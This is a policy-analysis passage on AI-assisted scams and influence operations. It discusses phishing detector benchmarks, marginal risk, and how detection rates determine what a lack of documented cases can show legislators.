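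That effect depends on the chance of proving AI use. Suppose scammers have a 5% chance of being convicted, and that using AI adds $750,000 to the fine. If prosecutors can prove AI use in 40% of cases involving a commercial chatbot, the expected extra fine is $15,000. If they can prove it in only 4% of cases involving an open-weight model on a scammer's own computer, the expected extra fine is $1,500. The penalty would then give scammers a reason to switch to open-weight models.

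The incentive to hide AI use may be small in practice. Scammers already have reasons to avoid commercial chatbots or hide their use, since providers ban their accounts and victims may recognise AI writing. Many also live abroad and may never pay a US fine, which weakens both the deterrent and the incentive to hide. The burden on prosecutors is more predictable, because the bill would require them to prove AI use, which the defence can dispute, even when they may already have enough evidence of ordinary fraud. Increasing penalties based on the number of victims or the size of the loss would address the harm more directly.

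### Judging the fraud without judging its authorship

Email phishing filters judge whether a message is fraudulent, not whether AI wrote it. Chen and colleagues tested five academic and five industrial detectors, without retraining them, on public collections of human-written and AI-written messages. They scored the detectors on a scale where 1 means perfect classification and 0 means no better than chance.

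Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the AI-written collections. The best score on human-written messages was 0.78, and that detector's score fell to 0.53 on the AI-written ones, while one weak detector's score rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that AI authorship caused the difference, because the collections also differed in other ways.

Their controlled tests, which compared three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages, are more informative. The results varied significantly with the method. The best detector scored 0.74 on one set of rewrites and 0.46 on another. Every set contained the same scams, so the change in wording must have affected the detectors.

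Detection also depended on which model wrote the messages. When Chen and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed only the model, the detector that had done best on human-written messages caught just 7.4% of one model's phishing messages, while another detector caught 87.8%. Both scored only about 0.20 overall on that collection, so the second detector probably also flagged many more legitimate messages.

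Among messages that the best academic detector caught, Chen and colleagues then compared the ones the best industrial detector missed with the ones it also caught. Across five models, urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed messages. Requests to log in or submit information were also less common, but a conversational tone was about as common in both groups. These are correlations, but they suggest that the industrial detector relied more on familiar signs of fraud than on signs of machine writing.

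AI can weaken some of those signs. Phishing messages used more persuasive language than legitimate ones in the human-written collections, but this difference largely disappeared in the AI-written collections. Chatbots made legitimate messages more persuasive too. Developers therefore need to test their filters on both scams and legitimate messages written by AI, even if the filters don't try to identify the author.

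The benchmark covers only detectors that focus on text. An email service can also check the sender's history and where a link leads, and a bank can delay an unusually large payment to a new recipient. Those checks can work even when the scam's wording contains no clues.

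## What a lack of detected cases can show policymakers

Legislators considering new rules on AI misuse often ask how many cases investigators have documented. A low count can mean that few operators use AI, or that investigators recognise few of those who do. To tell which is true, legislators need to know the detection rate, meaning the share of AI-assisted operations that investigators expose as AI-assisted.

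### The argument for restraint

The argument for waiting has four steps:

1. New rules have costs, so they should respond to harm that people have observed.
2. Observed harm means documented cases.
3. Investigators have documented few cases of serious harm from AI misuse.
4. Legislators should therefore hold back.

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

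Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a more moderate position in a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy. They wanted a "high evidentiary standard" for risks used to justify "highly committal" policy, but they also called for incident reporting and monitoring. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote both Casado and the Bommasani group as examples of a view they think can backfire.

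a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a podcast episode with Casado, makes a strong case that uncertainty about regulation already discourages open-source releases and favours large companies over startups. It recommends rules against bad behaviour that apply whatever technology is used, and the law on wire fraud already works that way.

People can observe harm without documenting it as an AI case, because operators disguise their use of AI. Scam victims usually notice that their money is gone, even if nobody can tell whether a model wrote the messages. If nobody uncovers an influence operation, its readers may go on believing that its accounts belong to ordinary people. A count of documented AI cases can therefore miss AI's part in known scams and miss some influence operations entirely.

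### When silence is informative

Suppose that 50 operations use AI, and that investigators have the same chance, *d*, of exposing each one as AI-assisted. If the exposures are independent, then:

P(no cases) = (1 − *d*)⁵⁰

| Chance of exposing each operation | Chance of exposing none of the 50 | Number of operations that could plausibly stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | About 600 |
| 2% | 36% | About 150 |
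| 5% | 8% | About 60 |
| 20% | About 1 in 70,000 | 13 |

The last column shows the largest number of operations that could exist with at least a 5% chance of finding none. This number is roughly 3/*d*, by the same rule that gives an upper bound on a detector's error rate after a test with no errors.

Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that there are five AI-assisted operations or 50, and then learns that investigators have found none. If the detection rate is 20%, the probability that there are 50 drops from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. If it is 2%, the probability drops only to 29%. If investigators have no chance of recognising AI use, it stays at 50%.

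*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to safety tests in which people try to get harmful answers from a model. Suppose 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. This result is about 14 times as likely if the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence of a low rate, but only if the tests would probably have found harmful answers at a higher rate. Kaur concludes that testers who can't run many more tests have to make each one more sensitive.

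The table can also overstate how much a lack of detected cases shows, because detections may not be independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that investigators have a method that works on every operation, and an 80% chance that they have no working method. The average detection rate is still 20%, but the chance of finding nothing is 80%, rather than the 1 in 70,000 it would be if detections were independent. Something like this could happen if many operators moved to the same open-weight model and edited its output in similar ways.

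Investigators have documented many AI-assisted operations, so the debate is about how common they are. The answer depends on the detection rate as well as the number of documented cases. Ten documented cases would suggest about 50 operations if investigators detect 20% of them, and about 500 if they detect 2%.

### What AI adds

Even with a perfect count of AI-assisted operations, legislators would not know how much harm AI had added. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a method for judging this added risk, which they call marginal risk. An analyst names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that open-weight models increase the risk. The analyst then considers how easily new defences could help and states the remaining assumptions.

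Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. The studies of disinformation and of spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to one target) gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues expected existing email filters to catch spear-phishing whether or not AI wrote it. Later tests by Chen and colleagues give some reason to doubt that, because most filters did worse on AI-written phishing.

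Asking about marginal risk keeps people from blaming AI for fraud that would have happened anyway, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this estimate from historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement. The rates and reports cover only what earlier investigators noticed, so changes in detection can look like effects of AI.

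| | Before AI | After AI | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection improves | 200 operations, 20% found | 200 operations, 30% found | A rise from 40 to 60, although nothing changed |
| AI helps operators hide | 200 operations, 30% found | 300 operations, 20% found | 60 both times, although operations rose by half |

The answer also depends on what the analyst compares AI with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If ten successive models each raise scam losses by 3%, each looks almost harmless compared with the previous one, but together they raise losses by 34%. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns of this "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases go unnoticed.

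The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. One commenter replied that an extra developer may add little risk when others could cause the same disaster. The same reasoning applies to scams, since a scammer who already has a fluent chatbot gains little from another. This supports regulating the next chatbot lightly, but it doesn't show that chatbots as a whole have added little risk.

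Small percentages can also hide large harms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. US victims reported losing over $8 billion to investment fraud in 2025, so a 5% increase would cost them more than $400 million.

### What researchers have measured so far

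Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 papers and reports on the harms of generative AI for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, all with surveys or one-off experiments. (Nimmo investigates influence operations at OpenAI but contributed in a personal capacity.)

Lai and colleagues also held a workshop with 16 investigators and researchers, who agreed on four questions that any serious measurement must answer:

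- How will the study detect AI-generated content?
- What is the baseline?
- Is the system under study a controlled one, like a hospital, or a sprawling one, like a democracy?
- What else could have caused the change?

Scams have a better baseline than influence operations. Police and regulators were recording fraud losses long before chatbots, so researchers and agencies can check whether reported fraud has grown since 2022 without identifying every AI-written message. Most of the earlier evidence on influence operations consists of separate case studies that nobody has combined into a baseline, so agencies can't make the same comparison for covert propaganda.

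A change in losses could still have many causes. Lai and colleagues mention proposals to study natural experiments, such as sudden policy changes. If a country blocked a popular chatbot, for example, researchers could compare scams there with scams in similar countries. A relative fall would suggest that the chatbot had contributed, even if nobody could tell which messages it had written. If nothing changed, scammers might not have needed the chatbot, or might have switched to another.

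*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench bad policies but waiting for proof can leave people unprotected. It finds that AI-enabled scams are well documented, but that data on how common and serious they are remains limited. Most of the evidence on harm from fake content comes from databases of reported incidents, but victims are often too embarrassed to report fraud.

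Bengio and colleagues write that real-world use of AI for manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread". They also write that there is limited systematic evidence that such use is widespread, or more effective than human work. The second statement is better supported. Nobody knows the detection rate, so a shortage of evidence is a weak basis for saying that use is not widespread. They also cite a finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. If the classification caught only one in five AI-generated items, the true share would be about 5%.

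Bengio and colleagues judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to a recent increase in phishing and deepfakes, because AI is capable of the work and several sources report criminals using it. This is good evidence that AI played some part, but it doesn't show how large the increase would have been without AI.

### Whether hidden misuse can justify any fear

If a lack of detected cases proves so little, someone could claim that thousands of perfect AI operations are under way. No finding could refute that claim, because the person making it could treat the lack of evidence as a sign of the operations' skill.

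But ignorance about the detection rate doesn't support the claim that hidden misuse is common either. In the example above, a legislator who learned that investigators had no chance of recognising AI use kept the same 50% estimate. The lack of detected cases never made the larger number of operations more likely. Anyone who argues that hidden misuse is common needs another reason to think so, and should be able to say roughly how many operations they expect, why investigators would miss them and what finding would change their mind.

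AI-assisted scams can't have taken more money than all scams combined, so any claim about hidden AI fraud has to fit a reasonable estimate of total scam losses, including unreported ones. Claims about hidden influence operations can't be checked this way because there is no count of how many opinions such operations have changed.

How much evidence a rule needs should also depend on what the rule does. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which sets requirements for how developers work, such as documentation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue the opposite for process rules, because these can produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include incident reports, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection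 for whistleblowers.

This is closer to the Bommasani group's position than the dispute suggests, because that group reserved its high standard for highly committal policies. The formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake shows why both can be right. Suppose that adopting a reporting rule needlessly does one unit of harm, and that lacking it when there are 50 operations does nine. The rule is then worth adopting if the probability of 50 operations is above 10%. If a ban on open-weight models would do as much harm when unnecessary as it would prevent when needed, it is worth adopting only if that probability is above 50%. The legislator left with an estimate of 29% should adopt the reporting rule and reject the ban.

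Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that a democracy shouldn't avoid a rule because of what the rule might reveal. Their reply is weaker on privacy, because monitoring for misuse means looking at what ordinary customers write. Rules for large developers would also reveal little about operators who run open-weight models on their own computers.

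### Ways to measure the detection rate

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to run test operations whose use of AI is known. Researchers could set up harmless networks of accounts on a closed copy of a platform, or on the real one with the company's permission and safeguards for users. Investigators would then search for the networks without knowing how many there were.

Suppose investigators expose 4 of 20 AI-assisted test operations. The measured rate is 20%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. That range is still useful because, even at 6%, the chance of exposing none of 50 similar operations would be under 5%. If the investigators exposed none of the 20 test operations, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

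The test should also include operations run entirely by people. Kaur points out that a method's success rate means little without its false alarm rate. An investigator who labels 18 of 20 AI-assisted operations "AI" has learned very little if he also gives 17 of 20 human ones the same label. Making the tests realistic is the hardest part, and it matters because a rate measured on clumsy imitations doesn't apply to the work of a professional propaganda firm.

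Seized devices let analysts measure detection on real operations instead of imitations. Suppose police raid 40 fraud gangs for reasons unrelated to AI, and the phones and computers show that 24 of the gangs used chatbots. If analysts who had seen only the gangs' messages had already identified AI in 6 of those 24, their detection rate was about 25%. Gangs that get raided may be more careless than others, which would make the rate look too high. Some may also have deleted their chatbot records, and the 24 would then leave out the gangs that hid their AI use best.

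Researchers can use leaks in the same way if the leaks contain working records, such as drafts or internal chats, rather than sales material. A leak usually covers only one organisation, so researchers would need several to estimate a general rate.

An independent auditor could also draw a random sample of the operations that a provider had linked to its own model, then check how many of them outside investigators had already recognised as AI-assisted. If outsiders had recognised 15 out of 100, their reports would be missing most of the operations that the provider knew about. To find out what the provider had missed, the auditor would have to examine a random sample of other accounts under strict privacy rules. Neither sample would include operators who used open-weight models on their own computers, so this method works best alongside evidence from seized devices.

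All these rates will go out of date as models and operators change, so an agency should repeat the measurements and publish them with its counts. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) similarly recommends that reports of suspected AI use in academic publishing give the initial probability, the evidence, the tolerated rate of false accusations and the detection rate at that tolerance. Instead of "we found no AI-assisted operations", an agency would write "we examined 300 operations with a method that finds about 20% of AI use and found none", which would give legislators figures they could calculate with.

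### When counts are too high

Counts of documented cases can also overstate AI misuse. If investigators examine 500 operations run without AI and wrongly attribute 1% of them to AI, they will report five false cases. A legislator who assumed a detection rate of 2% would then infer 250 AI-assisted operations from these five errors. Dividing the count by a low detection rate therefore makes sense only after removing the false positives.

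Losses from all fraud can also be mislabelled as losses from AI-assisted fraud. *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a report on AI and fraud by Experian, a data company that also sells fraud-prevention services. It cites US Federal Trade Commission figures showing that people lost $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, 27% more than in 2024. Those figures cover all fraud, whether or not AI was involved. Even if AI had caused the whole increase, it would account for about $3.4 billion, roughly a fifth of the total. Some or all of the increase could have other causes, such as better reporting.

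The CBS News headline *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* continues "as AI fuels fraud", but the figure covers people who have encountered any cyber scam, with or without AI. A reader could easily conclude that 90% of Americans had encountered AI fraud.

Companies that sell protection benefit when customers believe AI has made fraud worse. Those that build or invest in AI gain if legislators think the danger is unproven. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also criticise the Bommasani group's article for not listing five authors' company ties. The article was later updated with a note that several authors, whom it doesn't name, had unlisted affiliations. These interests are a good reason to ask for the underlying data, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

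Calling ordinary fraud "AI fraud" can lead to bad policy even when the losses are real. A government that believed the label might spend money on deepfake detectors when delaying suspicious payments could protect victims of every kind of scam. It might also restrict useful models without reducing losses.

### Whether the known cases are typical

Many of the AI-assisted operations that investigators have exposed look crude, including most of those that Graphika reviewed. One explanation is that most operators use AI crudely. Another is that crude operations are easier to find. The documented cases can't settle the question, because both explanations can produce the same record:

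| | Crude share of all AI-assisted operations | Chance of exposing a crude one, compared with a careful one | Crude share of documented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use is mostly crude | 90% | The same | 90% |
| Crude use gets found | 50% | Ten times as high | 91% |

Technical limits no longer explain crude work well. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda. Operators who take some care can therefore get persuasive text from a model, and some have, as the Iranian articles in legitimate outlets showed. At least part of the crudeness in other collections probably comes from how investigators found the cases.

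Low engagement is harder to explain this way. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that people who see competing views are harder to persuade. Careful operators face these obstacles too, so undetected operations may be better written than the known ones but not much more influential.

Records from seized devices could help show whether AI-assisted operations are mostly crude or whether crude ones are simply easier to find. If police seized the records of 20 AI-assisted operations that they had found through payments or informants, about 18 should be crude under the first explanation, but only about 10 under the second. Researchers would have to agree on what counts as crude before looking at the records, and judge each operation without knowing how police had found it.
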